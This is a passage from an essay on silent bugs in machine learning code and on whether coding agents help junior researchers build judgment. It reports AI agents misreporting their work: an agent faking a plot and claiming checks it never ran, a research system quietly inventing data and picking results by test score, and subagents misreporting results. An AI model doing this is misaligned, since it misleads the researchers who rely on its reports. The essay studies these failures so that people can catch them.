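Here *n̄* is the average number of tokens in a micro-batch, and Cov(*n*, *m*) is the covariance, which is positive if longer micro-batches tend to have higher mean losses and negative if lower. In the example, the covariance is −20 and *n̄* is 50, which gives the difference of 0.4. If all micro-batches have the same number of tokens, the covariance and the error are both zero, so a programmer who tested the code on texts of equal length would have found nothing wrong.

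Someone had noticed the problem in 2021, and Benjamin Marie rediscovered it in October 2024, according to Unsloth's *Bugs in LLM Training* (2024). To find the cause, developers at Unsloth, which makes a training library, kept the effective batch size at 16 and varied the number of pieces they split it into. The loss was higher when they used more pieces. Other researchers had seen the same effect when they added up the gradients at higher precision, which counted against a popular explanation, rounding error. When Unsloth's developers removed the division by the number of tokens, the loss curves coincided, so the division had to be at fault.

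They also claimed that the faulty method always gives a higher loss, and offered a proof for a small case. In the proof, they assumed that every text has the same total loss, which gives short texts a higher loss per token. Without this assumption, the faulty loss can be too high or too low. If the micro-batch of 90 tokens had a mean loss of 2.0 and the one of 10 tokens had 1.0, the correct loss would be 1.9, but the faulty method would still give 1.5.

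Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) traces the error to the standard loss that the library computed automatically for users' convenience. The loss function received only one micro-batch at a time, without the token counts of the others. The company said the problem had existed "for some time", and it wrote a fix within a day.

It is unclear how much harm the bug did. Unsloth compared models trained with and without accumulation and found that their weights differed more as the number of pieces grew. But a difference in weights doesn't show that either model was worse, and Unsloth had its own library to promote.

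This episode partly supports both sides of the dispute. A junior researcher who wrote the training loop by hand would still have had the bug if they called a standard loss function and divided by the number of micro-batches, which looks sensible. A comparison between two runs that should have agreed revealed the bug, and someone can make that comparison without having written the code. But people had to know that the two runs should agree, and Unsloth's developers had to know what the loss function divided by to find the cause. Someone could plausibly learn that from writing a loss function.

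The same mistake had already appeared in the evaluation code of Keras, a tool for building networks with Google's TensorFlow library. With three examples split into batches of two and one, whose mean losses were 10 and 9, Keras reported an average loss of 9.5 instead of about 9.67. In that case the error affected only the reported number, not the training.

### How often silent bugs occur and who catches them

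The Keras example comes from *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), the first systematic study of silent bugs in a machine learning library. Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues went through 1,168 closed bug reports about Keras and found 77 silent bugs that users could reproduce and developers had fixed. The largest group, about 30%, produced wrong calculations. Another 13% corrupted models during saving or loading. In one report, a small network's accuracy fell from 100% to 50% after the user saved and reloaded it.

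The researchers also surveyed 103 users, of whom 72.8% considered silent bugs a bigger problem than bugs that crash or freeze a program. For each of the seven types of bug, 28% to 55% of respondents said they had encountered it. The true figures may be higher, since people can't report a bug they never noticed. One respondent wrote about wrong parameter settings, "I may have not noticed it if the model converges anyway".

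Seventy-seven out of 1,168 is under 7%, but that isn't the chance that an experiment contains a silent bug, because Tambon and colleagues counted only library errors that somebody had noticed, reported and got fixed. They deliberately excluded users' own mistakes, the kind a junior researcher mostly makes. Ben Braiek and Khomh conclude from earlier studies that the vast majority of bugs in training programs people write themselves don't cause crashes.

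The problem has not gone away as libraries have matured. In *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied PyTorch's compiler, which rewrites a model's code to make it run faster. PyTorch's developers marked 296 bug reports as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025, and 57 of them (19%) were cases where the compiler had made a model give wrong outputs without any warning. Compiler crashes accounted for almost exactly the same share. Five leading automatic testing tools together found only 33.8% of the silent compiler bugs that the researchers tried them on.

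Silent bugs can also go unnoticed for years. In *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a language model study old bug reports and write tests for similar errors in related functions. They found 31 new silent bugs in PyTorch, 74% of which had been there for more than three years. They sort silent bugs into nine types and find that eight have no general test of correctness. For those eight, someone has to know what output to expect in each case, because it depends on what the function is for and how the user calls it.

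Tools do better when they have something reliable to compare with. TTrace, for instance, runs one training step on many processors, runs it again on a single processor with simpler, trusted code, and compares the intermediate results. It estimates how much ordinary rounding could make the results differ and flags only larger differences. TTrace detected 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in Megatron-LM, a widely used system for training large models.

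Another tool, TrainCheck, learns from correct training programs which relationships should always hold and checks new runs against them. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with the training of BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion weights. The loss curve looked normal while copies of the weights on different processors, which should have matched, drifted apart. BLOOM's developers took ten days to notice and four more to find and fix the cause. According to the University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025), TrainCheck caught 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step, while existing methods caught two.

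These results somewhat overstate how useful the tools are to junior researchers, who are usually trying something new and have no trusted version to compare with. Gwardys designed his tool for that situation. It needs only a model and one batch of data, and it runs a set of sanity checks, which are quick tests whose right outcome is known beforehand. He inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into models from families he hadn't used while developing the tool, and it detected 78% of the bugs. An older set of checks caught 40%, and a program that monitors the training run caught 48%.

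He then turned to bugs that real programmers had made. Other researchers had collected 28 from a programmers' forum and reproduced them, but only 3 were of a kind his tool could detect. The same was true of 3 of 18 errors from the TrainCheck collection. The difference between these results and the 78% is probably the most useful finding in his paper for anyone who trains researchers. He could choose inserted bugs that violate some general rule about neural networks, such as that every weight should change during training. Most of the real bugs apparently broke no such rule, and finding them would require knowing what the particular program was supposed to do.

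Sometimes the code is correct and the hardware is at fault. *SDCs in the Wild* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that dealt with 40 incidents at ByteDance in which defective processors silently corrupted the training of language models. Such processors can pass general stress tests and fail only on particular training data. Even an experienced programmer would not find this kind of fault by looking only at the code.

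### When fixing the error changes the result

A silent bug matters most to research when it leads people to a wrong explanation. A later bug related to the gradient-accumulation error could have done this. To make several small batches act like one large one, a training program may have to divide each loss by the number of small batches. When proposing a fix, the developer mmathew23 explained that with version 4.57 of the transformers library, Unsloth's code and the library both did this division for some models, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3. With four small batches, a true loss of 1.2 would appear as 0.3.

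Anyone who ran Unsloth's published notebook for Qwen3-VL would therefore have seen a low loss on the training data and a much higher one on the evaluation data. The two losses agreed after the fix, so the gap was not evidence of overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples. But overfitting is the textbook explanation for such a gap, so beginners using the notebook would have learned to diagnose a problem that the model didn't have. The usual remedies for overfitting are to stop training earlier or collect more data.

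Li and colleagues describe a more expensive case, in which a language model in the OLMo family failed to converge, meaning that its loss never settled at a good value, because of a bug in PyTorch's compiler. Researchers who see this have many plausible explanations. The learning rate may be too high, the data may contain long stretches of junk, or the network design may be unstable. Each of these could turn into a finding, for example that a certain design doesn't work for large models, and other groups might then avoid that design for years because of an unrelated compiler bug.

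In both cases the faulty result looked bad, which gave people a reason to investigate. Leaked test data and badly configured baselines usually make a new method look good, so nobody has the same reason to look for a bug. Suppose 100 experiments contain silent bugs, half of which lower the new method's score and half of which raise it. If researchers find 40 of the 50 bugs that lower the score but only 10 of the 50 that raise it, 50 bugs remain, and 40 of them favor the new method. The published results would then be biased toward new methods, even though every researcher was honest and the original bugs were evenly split.

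## What skepticism do silent bugs teach, and does it survive when an agent writes the code?

Many researchers start to distrust their own good results after silent bugs have misled them a few times. In a list of lessons from his work, the alignment researcher Leo Gao says he treats any surprising result in his own experiments as 80% likely to be a bug until proven otherwise. He looks for bugs before he tries to explain the result, and if he finds none, he keeps in mind that one may remain. A reader who had spent half a year learning machine learning replied that in several experiments they had incorrectly set up attention, the part of a language model that combines information from different words, and had concluded that it didn't do much.

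The 80% is presumably a rough guess from experience, but a calculation shows how it could be right. Suppose people try 100 new ideas. Two of them really raise accuracy by ten points, and bugs make it look as if another eight do. A ten-point gain then has an 8 / (8 + 2) = 80% chance of coming from a bug. Smaller gains deserve less suspicion. If 24 ideas really raise accuracy by one point and bugs make it look as if another eight do, the chance is 8 / (8 + 24) = 25%. Gao's advice therefore works only for people who know which results are surprising. A beginner who doesn't know what a probe for false statements should score won't be surprised by 97%.

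Karpathy's *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* is the classic guide to this habit. He builds an experiment up from simple parts, states at each step what he expects to happen, and investigates if it doesn't. He adds one complication at a time, because a bug can stay hidden almost indefinitely when several untested ones are added together. In his experience, patience and attention to detail correlate with success in this field more strongly than any other qualities.

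### What each sanity check rules out

Much of Karpathy's recipe consists of sanity checks, and the cheapest one takes place before any training. A classifier's loss on one example is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct class. An untrained network should give each of *K* classes a probability of about 1/*K*, so its loss should be close to

−ln(1/*K*) = ln *K*

With ten equally common classes, an untrained classifier should start with a loss of about ln 10, or 2.30. A starting loss of 6.91 is ln 1,000, which suggests that the programmer reused a network built for 1,000 classes and forgot to replace its last layer. A starting loss of 0.23 suggests that the code divides the loss by ten somewhere. Checking the starting loss can't detect wrong labels, because an untrained network's loss is about the same whatever the labels are. It would also have missed the gradient-accumulation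 error of 2024, because every token has roughly the same loss in an untrained language model, so averaging the losses incorrectly barely changes the result.

Next, Karpathy trains the network on a single batch of as few as two examples. The loss should fall almost to zero, because even a poor network can memorize two answers. Hanna (2023) teaches the same test to students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in *Practical Tips when Training Neural Networks*. If the two examples belong to different classes and the loss stays at 0.69, which is ln 2, the network is still doing no better than chance, perhaps because the optimizer never changes its weights. Passing this test shows that the network can learn something from its data, but not that the labels are right, because it can memorize wrong labels just as easily.

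Karpathy checks whether a model uses its inputs at all by retraining it with every input set to zero, which should make its score worse. If 90% of the examples belong to one class, a model can score 90% by always predicting that class, and it will do just as well on zeros.

Another common test, which Karpathy's recipe doesn't include, is to train on shuffled labels. If a researcher shuffles the labels of the whole data set, the statements no longer carry any information about them, and a probe should score about 50% on the test. A score of 80% would mean that the labels reach the probe in some other way, for example because the code includes them among the inputs. Shuffling also exposes cherry-picking. On 100 test statements, the score of a guessing probe has a standard deviation of 5 points. If a researcher fits a probe at each of 32 layers and keeps the best, that probe will score around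 60% even with shuffled labels, assuming the layers' scores vary independently. But shuffling would not reveal that all the false statements lack a full stop, because it also breaks the connection between punctuation and labels. The score would fall to 50% and the experiment would look sound.

Reading the inputs would reveal the missing full stops. Karpathy does this immediately before the data enter the network, because code that runs after an earlier check could still change them. With a language model, this means turning the numbers back into text, which can also reveal a missing chat template or start token. Karpathy says he can't count how many times this check has saved him. To test whether code mixes information between examples in a batch, he makes the loss depend on the output for only one example and computes the gradient for every input. A nonzero gradient for any other example's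 input shows that the code is mixing them.

Reproducing a known baseline tests the evaluation code. If a published model scores 64% on a set of math problems and a researcher's code gives it 50%, the researcher should fix the code or its settings before claiming to have improved on the model. This check only works if the published score is right.

Karpathy fixes the random seed while he looks for bugs, but researchers judging a finished result should repeat the experiment with different seeds. Suppose scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and a new method beats an old one by 1 point on average over five seeds each. The difference has a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/5), or 0.63 points, so the gain is only 1.6 standard errors and could easily be luck. Running more seeds can rule out luck but not most bugs, because they are present with every seed.

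### A result that was too good

In 2023, *"Low-Resource" Text Classification* reported that gzip, an ordinary program for compressing files, could help to classify texts about as well as some neural networks. The idea is that two similar texts take up little more space when compressed together than one of them does alone. If *C*(*x*) is the compressed size of text *x*, and *xy* is the two texts joined together, the distance between them is

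[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

To classify a new text, the program finds the *k* closest training texts and takes their most common label. The method has no weights to train, yet it reportedly beat BERT, a well-known language model, on all five data sets of an unfamiliar kind.

This is surprising enough for Gao's rule to apply. *Low-Resource Text Classification* (2023), a blog post about the method, recounts how the blogger Ken Schutte looked into the paper and noticed that the researchers had set *k* to 2, which is an odd choice. If the two closest texts have the same label, the closest one alone would have given the same answer, and if their labels differ, there is no majority, so there seems to be no reason to use a second neighbor.

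Schutte's suspicion led to the question of how the program handled ties. Sinai (2023), who wrote his own version of the method, explains that the original code calculated accuracy in a biased way when the labels tied. It counted the answer as correct if either label was right. He adds that the code classified and scored the texts in the same loop, which made this hard to see. If both neighbors have the right label for a share *a* of the test texts, and exactly one does for a share *b*, then

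fair accuracy = *a* + *b*/2

reported accuracy = *a* + *b*

With *a* = 50% and *b* = 30%, a method that breaks ties at random scores 65%, but the code would report 80%. One of the researchers replied that this wasn't a bug, because the code deliberately reported the best possible outcome of a tie and an appendix to the paper explained it. Even so, the score isn't comparable with that of a model that has to give one answer.

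Shuffling the labels would have exposed the problem. With two equally common classes, at least one of two random labels is right 75% of the time, so the program would have scored 75% on data it couldn't learn anything from. Rerunning the researchers' code would only have reproduced the inflated score. Shuffling labels is a standard check, but someone first had to think the result was worth checking.

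### Knowing the checks and knowing when to use them

Knowing the checks is the easier part of the skill. Karpathy covers most of them in a blog post. Without writing any code by hand, a junior researcher could learn them in an afternoon and have a coding agent run them.

Researchers also need a sense of when something is wrong, partly because they can't run every check every time. Repeating an experiment with five seeds takes five times as much computing, which is trivial for a linear probe and infeasible for the largest language models. A list of checks is also never complete. For example, no standard list includes a warning about setting *k* to 2.

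This sense depends on knowing what results to expect and how the program produces them. People can learn that 97% is unusually high by seeing many probe results, whoever wrote the code. Anyone who understands how the neighbors vote can work out on paper that *k* = 2 is odd. Writing the classifier is a more reliable way to notice this, because the programmer has to decide what happens in a tie. But the researchers who made that decision were satisfied with it, and an outsider became suspicious by reading their work. Writing code by hand therefore seems to be a fairly good way to develop this sense, but it can't be the only one.

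Agents can now do much of the work of tracing a suspicion to its cause, which is where experience with code might matter most. *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a programmer's account of long days with Claude Code and Codex, says the agents were very good at finding a fault once someone told them where to look. They made about 100 small comparisons of a program's inputs and outputs, which the programmer would never have done by hand. But the agents also claimed to have removed all of one kind of shortcut from the code when some remained, and they rarely saved the code behind their data analyses, which made the results hard to check.

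### How agent-written research goes wrong

The physicist Matthew Schwartz, whose project Karamanis uses to argue against delegation, kept a detailed record of an agent's errors and published it as *Vibe physics* on Anthropic's website in March 2026. He chose a problem suited to a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself. The task was to correct a prediction about the debris from particle collisions at a point where the usual approximations fail. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 only text prompts and never edited its files. The resulting physics paper went through more than 110 drafts in two weeks.

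Some errors were not visible in the output. When Schwartz asked for a plot with an uncertainty band, Claude dropped one source of uncertainty because it seemed too large, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. The fake plot looked excellent, and the correct version that Schwartz obtained after many checks looked similar.

The most serious error was in the central formula, on which all the later results depended. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz didn't notice at first, and he needed hours to confirm that it was wrong. Claude also reported verifying things it hadn't checked. Schwartz had GPT and Gemini review the calculations, which helped, but in a few cases all three models missed the same terms.

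Schwartz distrusted one logarithmic term because of his experience, but he found other errors with cross-checks that are standard in his field, such as testing whether a formula agrees with known results in a simpler case. Each check revealed bugs. Schwartz had to tell Claude which checks to run, but Claude could then do one in about five minutes. A student who didn't know how to do it might have needed two weeks. A junior researcher with a list of the standard checks could have asked for them too, but would have been much less likely to question the central formula, whose error even Schwartz missed at first.

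Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, set up an experiment in which they could recognize a result that was too good. They asked two AI systems that carry out whole research projects, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, to develop a method for sorting sequences of colored shapes by a hidden rule. They had secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that found the rule would be marked wrong on those cases and score only about 80% or 70%.

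In three of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported a score of 100%, and in another it reported 97.5% where the limit was 70%. The researchers read the code and found that the system had used only part of the data provided or made up new data, sometimes without saying so in its papers. It had not trained on the test data. They found the same problem in a run that scored 80.3%, where the limit was 80%. On the full test of 10,000 examples, that excess would be less than one standard error, so no one would have had reason to check the code based on the score alone.

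Luo and colleagues also tested how the systems choose which experiment to report. They showed each system five versions of a project and reversed the test scores, so that the version with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. The AI Scientist v2 then chose the version with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0% before the reversal. Choosing by test score inflates the reported result, just as keeping the best of many layers does.

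Someone who reads only the finished paper is unlikely to notice any of this. When the researchers asked another AI model to judge whether projects contained such flaws, it was right 51% of the time with the paper alone, which is about chance, and 74% with the logs and code as well. The researchers had planted some of the flaws, and both systems ran on models that are now old. Still, the result suggests that people who delegate research need access to the code and some ability to read it, though not necessarily to write it.

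More recent agents seem to make fewer errors of this kind. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, six days and $3,000 for model usage. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the results and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and a search of their logs found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented experiments to get a better result. Subagents misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to overturn the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error, as Gao would advise.

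The agents failed because of poor judgment. They tested good ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data and dropped them when the first results were disappointing. One agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Gao's rule offers little protection here, since nobody is surprised when a new idea fails. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same flaws as the human experts, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents couldn't tell which flaws mattered, and they added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

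The study covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them, so it can't show how often agents fail this way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control. A further run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, had similar problems.

### Does delegation remove the lessons or add to them?

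In *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us*, the supervisor tells both students, Alice and Bob, to think about what the answer should look like before looking at the code's output. This is good advice, but Bob's agent fixes its own mistakes, so he seldom finds out that a result he believed was wrong. Karamanis thinks these failures are what teach students.

But checking an agent's work can also expose a researcher to such failures quickly. Schwartz found more errors in two weeks than many students would meet in months of their own work. A junior who examined an agent's experiments as closely as Schwartz did might become suspicious sooner than one who wrote a few programs by hand.

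A silent bug makes a junior more skeptical only if the junior discovers it. Suppose a junior who codes by hand runs four experiments a month and discovers two silent bugs. With an agent, the same junior runs 40 experiments a month, four of which contain silent bugs. If the junior checks all 40 and finds three of the bugs, they get one more lesson than before and also see what normal looks like from 36 sound results. If the junior reads only the agent's summaries, all four bugs go unnoticed, and the false results help shape the junior's idea of how models behave.

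The evidence for either outcome is thin. Karamanis offers an argument and an invented story. Trials that tested people's debugging after they practiced with AI are more direct evidence, but finding a fault in a program that someone has called faulty is easier than suspecting a program that seems to work. On the other side, Schwartz says he never gets stuck anymore and is constantly learning, but he already had decades of experience.

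One amateur's experience suggests that suspicion may be easier to acquire than the ability to check results. The amateur had Claude run a small project on the inner workings of language models for about 36 hours, then couldn't bring themselves to write it up. The scripts didn't always do what the research log described, and obvious follow-up experiments were missing. The amateur distrusted the results but lacked the expertise to find out which were sound.

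Better agents will probably also leave fewer silent bugs for juniors to find. If the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues are typical, juniors will see more experiments in which the code works but the data or the comparison is badly chosen. These could be good practice in designing experiments, but they would teach little about finding bugs. Schwartz calls this kind of grunt work one of the main ways graduate students learn, and says that handing it to Claude was a relief.

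## How could faster iteration with AI build taste sooner?

People who hold the iteration view argue that juniors see few results because each one takes a finished experiment, and most of a beginner's work on an experiment is coding. If an agent writes the code, the junior finishes more experiments and has more bad guesses corrected in the same time. They can accept that debugging also teaches something, as long as it teaches more slowly than seeing results does.

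The argument also assumes that the junior researcher spends the saved hours on new experiments and on thinking about them, and that the agent's results are mostly correct. Its supporters seldom state these assumptions.

### Who recommends it

BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, makes the argument most directly in *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project*. Vibe-coding means describing a program in plain language and letting an AI system write it. BlueDot tells people with 30 hours for a small research project to leave all the coding to AI. It thinks such a sprint should train research taste, by which it means choosing experiments, forming hypotheses worth testing and updating one's intuitions after a surprise. It argues that taste develops only through many iterations, and that 30 hours are too few to learn engineering as well. BlueDot accepts that writing every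 line oneself is sometimes appropriate, but not in a sprint.

As a made-up but plausible example, suppose a participant has 30 hours and sets aside six for writing up. If each experiment takes two hours of planning and reading results plus five hours of coding, the remaining 24 hours are enough for three experiments. If an agent cuts the coding to half an hour per experiment, they are enough for nine.

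BlueDot offers no evidence that participants who delegate end up with better taste. Nanda would probably find building taste too ambitious a goal for 30 hours. He advises newcomers to his field to ignore taste at first and spend two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each.

Nanda is nevertheless enthusiastic about AI tools. He mentors in MATS, a program in which newcomers to alignment research spend several months writing a paper with weekly advice from an experienced researcher. In September 2025 he wrote that his trainees of six months earlier had been strikingly better than those of a year earlier, and he credited a good part of the difference to better language models. He is an experienced mentor, but his impression concerns what people produced under his supervision, not their taste. Trainees who see Nanda every week can rely on his judgment, and better tools would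 improve their output even if their own judgment stayed the same. He was also presumably comparing two different groups of people, so stronger applicants could explain some of the gain.

In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that language models are pretty good at junior-level work in a field and quite bad at expert work, so they are most useful to beginners. But he thinks people use them too passively. Someone who asks for a summary of a paper can't easily tell whether they have understood it, and would do better to have the model set exercises and mark their answers.

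Veteran programmer Kent Beck makes a similar claim about junior programmers in *The Bet On Juniors Just Got Better*. He has watched some of them spend twenty minutes comparing options that an AI system suggested, when they would once have spent three hours searching for the right one. They use the time saved to learn, for instance by asking how else they could have solved the problem or which tests are missing. Beck stresses that these juniors don't accept whatever the AI system produces, as they would in vibe coding, and that juniors won't learn this way unless employers manage them for learning instead of production.

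Beck also calculates what faster learning is worth to an employer. If 20% of juniors leave each year, the share who have left after *t* years is 1 − 0.8^*t*. If juniors take 24 months to pay off, 36% leave before then, compared with only 15% if they take nine months. The arithmetic is right, but Beck gives no data for the nine months, and a company that sells AI code review sponsored the essay. A programmer can also become worth their salary without developing any research taste.

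BlueDot and Beck agree about the time saved but disagree about what a junior should do with the code. Beck's juniors study it, while BlueDot's participants ask the model about it and move on to the next experiment.

### When does experience produce good judgment?

Seeing more outcomes doesn't always make people better judges. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had studied the errors of confident experts, while another psychologist, Gary Klein, had studied the skill of fire commanders who make good decisions within seconds. Despite their different starting points, they agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that an intuition deserves trust if two conditions hold. The environment must be regular enough that the cues a person notices predict what will happen, and the person must have had long practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those regularities. Fire commanders and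 experienced nurses often meet both conditions. People who pick stocks or forecast politics many years ahead don't, however long they have been doing it. Kahneman and Klein warn that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition deserves trust.

Robin Hogarth, who also studied intuition, distinguished kind learning environments, where feedback is accurate and plentiful, from wicked ones, where it misleads. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician known for predicting typhoid. The physician felt patients' tongues without washing his hands between them, so he was giving them the disease. Each correct prediction made him more confident, and seeing more patients would have made things worse.

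Machine learning researchers can fool themselves in much the same way. Someone who believes in a new method will tune it longer than the baseline and rerun it after a bad score. The method then wins, and the researcher believes in it more. An agent that can rerun any experiment within minutes makes this easier.

Honest feedback isn't sufficient either, because people can repeat a task for years without improving. Anders Ericsson used the term deliberate practice for exercises that target a particular weakness, with feedback and repeated correction. Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald combined 88 studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014) to estimate how much of the variation in performance is associated with the amount of deliberate practice. It was 26% for games, 21% for music, 18% for sports, 4% for education and less than 1% for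 professions. The association was also stronger in more predictable activities, as Kahneman and Klein would expect.

Ericsson objected that many of these studies counted ordinary practice as deliberate. Practice may still matter in professions despite the low figure, since professionals have all had a good deal of it and their performance is hard to measure. But the figure is a reason to doubt that a junior's taste will grow in proportion to the number of graphs they see. BlueDot's case is stronger if participants predict each result and work out why they were wrong than if they just run more experiments.

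Research on small models meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions fairly well for tactical taste. A junior researcher can guess which layer carries some information, check within minutes, and make the same sort of guess about the next model. Nanda tells newcomers to aim for a new plot every few minutes and to change their approach if they have learned nothing in two hours. The conditions are met less well when training one model takes weeks, because few groups can afford to repeat the run to check whether the result was luck.

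Strategic taste meets the conditions poorly, which is one of the main objections to the iteration view. Whether a direction was worth pursuing depends on what other groups discover and what the next models can do, and a junior researcher won't learn either any sooner by coding faster. No program can grade every research decision the way Go programs can grade every move. The field also keeps changing. Nanda describes fads in which many people pursue one line of work for about a year, find its limitations and move on, so a lesson from one fad may not apply to the next.

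Supporters of the iteration view can argue that if an agent turns a month-long pilot study into a week's work, a junior researcher can see four directions run into trouble in the time one used to take. The junior also has time to test ideas they would otherwise have dropped. This helps because researchers normally get no feedback on ideas they reject, so someone who keeps rejecting good ones may never find out. But a pilot study shows only whether an idea works. To learn whether the result matters to anyone else, the junior still needs a good mentor or several years.

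Kahneman and Klein also describe fractionated expertise, in which people have real skill in some parts of their job and unfounded confidence in others. A junior researcher who has read 200 probe results may judge probes very well and feel just as sure about which research direction will matter in two years. Faster iteration could widen this gap, because it improves tactical taste much more than strategic taste.

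### Do agents multiply the number of experiments?

Nobody seems to have counted how many experimental cycles juniors complete with and without an agent. OpenAI's figures come closest. They show a rise in experiments per person, but growth in the company's computing power may explain some of it. In one case, described in *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, the machine learning researcher Colin Raffel (2026) gave a model a basic description of some experiments. It wrote the scripts, debugged them and launched the jobs in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar, where he or one of his students would have needed a day or two. Most of the systematic evidence concerns programmers.

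The best-known early trial found that AI slowed experienced developers down. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, ran it between February and June 2025 and published it as *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers submitted 246 real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

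This result is now mainly of historical interest. The tools have improved a great deal, and the participants were experts working on familiar software, so they had less to gain than a beginner facing an unfamiliar library. But it is still a good reason not to rely on anyone's sense of how much faster they have become, including a junior's.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimated that AI now shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones, though both confidence intervals extend to a 9% slowdown. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, consider these figures unreliable because more and more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably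 also discouraged some from joining. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI, and the true speedup is likely to be larger.

Since then the estimates have become higher but less rigorous. One METR (2026) analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its own technical staff estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times on assisted tasks, relying on a language model's estimates of how long each task would have taken without AI. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, more than a third of them academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR's own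 employees, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of value.

For the iteration view, it matters whether the work AI speeds up is valuable. METR suspects that people use AI for tasks that now take little effort but aren't very important, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. A junior researcher who builds one with AI saves hours over building it by hand, but doesn't test any hypothesis.

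Thomas Kwa (2026), who works at METR, tried to infer the gain in research from the gain in code. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend a share *β* of their time on coding, code output grows by a factor *M* and the rest of their work gets no faster, a standard economic model gives the growth in their total output as

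*U* = *M*^*β*

With *β* = 0.5 and *M* = 8, *U* is about 2.8. Kwa lowers this to roughly 2.5 because AI probably speeds up unimportant code more than important code. He says *U* could be below 2 if agents write longer programs for the same purpose or if much of the new code is barely useful. Some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion. His examples of barely useful code include redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. A junior researcher could learn a lot from doing that, even if it may be a poor use of a senior researcher's day.

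In the newest experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same machine learning training script run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to reach what those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast. The pilot had no AI-free group, so it shows only that better models still help on a task with a clear score.

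Outsiders can't easily check the larger claims from AI companies. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence it found most informative. Together, the published figures make it plausible that agents double or triple what a researcher gets done, but they don't support a tenfold increase.

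### Computing time and attention

Part of the reason is simple arithmetic. If coding takes a share *c* of the time for an experiment and an agent makes it *s* times as fast, the whole experiment becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *c* + *c*/*s*)

In the imagined sprint, coding took five of every seven hours, so *c* is 5/7. Coding ten times as fast would make each experiment 2.8 times as fast. Even if the code appeared instantly, each experiment would be only 3.5 times as fast, because planning and reading the results would still take two hours.

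Training time reduces the speedup further. If the junior also has to wait six hours for a model to train, each experiment takes 13 hours by hand and 8.5 with the agent, a gain of about 1.5 times. An agent can run other experiments in parallel during the wait, but only if somebody pays for the processors, as Raffel points out. The iteration view therefore fits linear probes and other work on small, already trained models much better than training large ones.

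Parallel runs also require a person to read more results. Someone who spends two hours thinking about each experiment can get through only twelve in 24 hours, however many agents are at work. Software companies already have this problem. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from 718 firms to compare their work before and after they adopted coding agents. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), lines of code rose by 30%, but the number of finished features did not change significantly. Proposed changes took 49% longer to become part of the product, and the share that reviewers sent back for corrections almost doubled.

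Those firms at least had reviewers who could refuse bad work. A junior working alone can skip the checking, and will then run more experiments but get a smaller share of results that can be trusted. Raffel already sees something like this in the paper drafts that prospective students send him. He would bet that a language model produced the idea, wrote the code, ran the experiments and wrote the text. He expects conferences to receive far more mediocre papers within a year or two. These students have completed an experimental cycle in the sense that they have results, but they may not have made a single research decision.

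The objection that more results mean less thought about each is therefore a good one, but juniors can avoid using agents that way. Nanda asks newcomers to spend at least an hour after each small project reviewing what worked, what failed and what they would do differently. Someone who finishes a project every two days easily has time for that, but someone who runs ten agents overnight would have ten hours of review to do the next morning. There must be a point beyond which a junior learns more by starting fewer experiments, and it probably comes well before the limit of what the agents can run.

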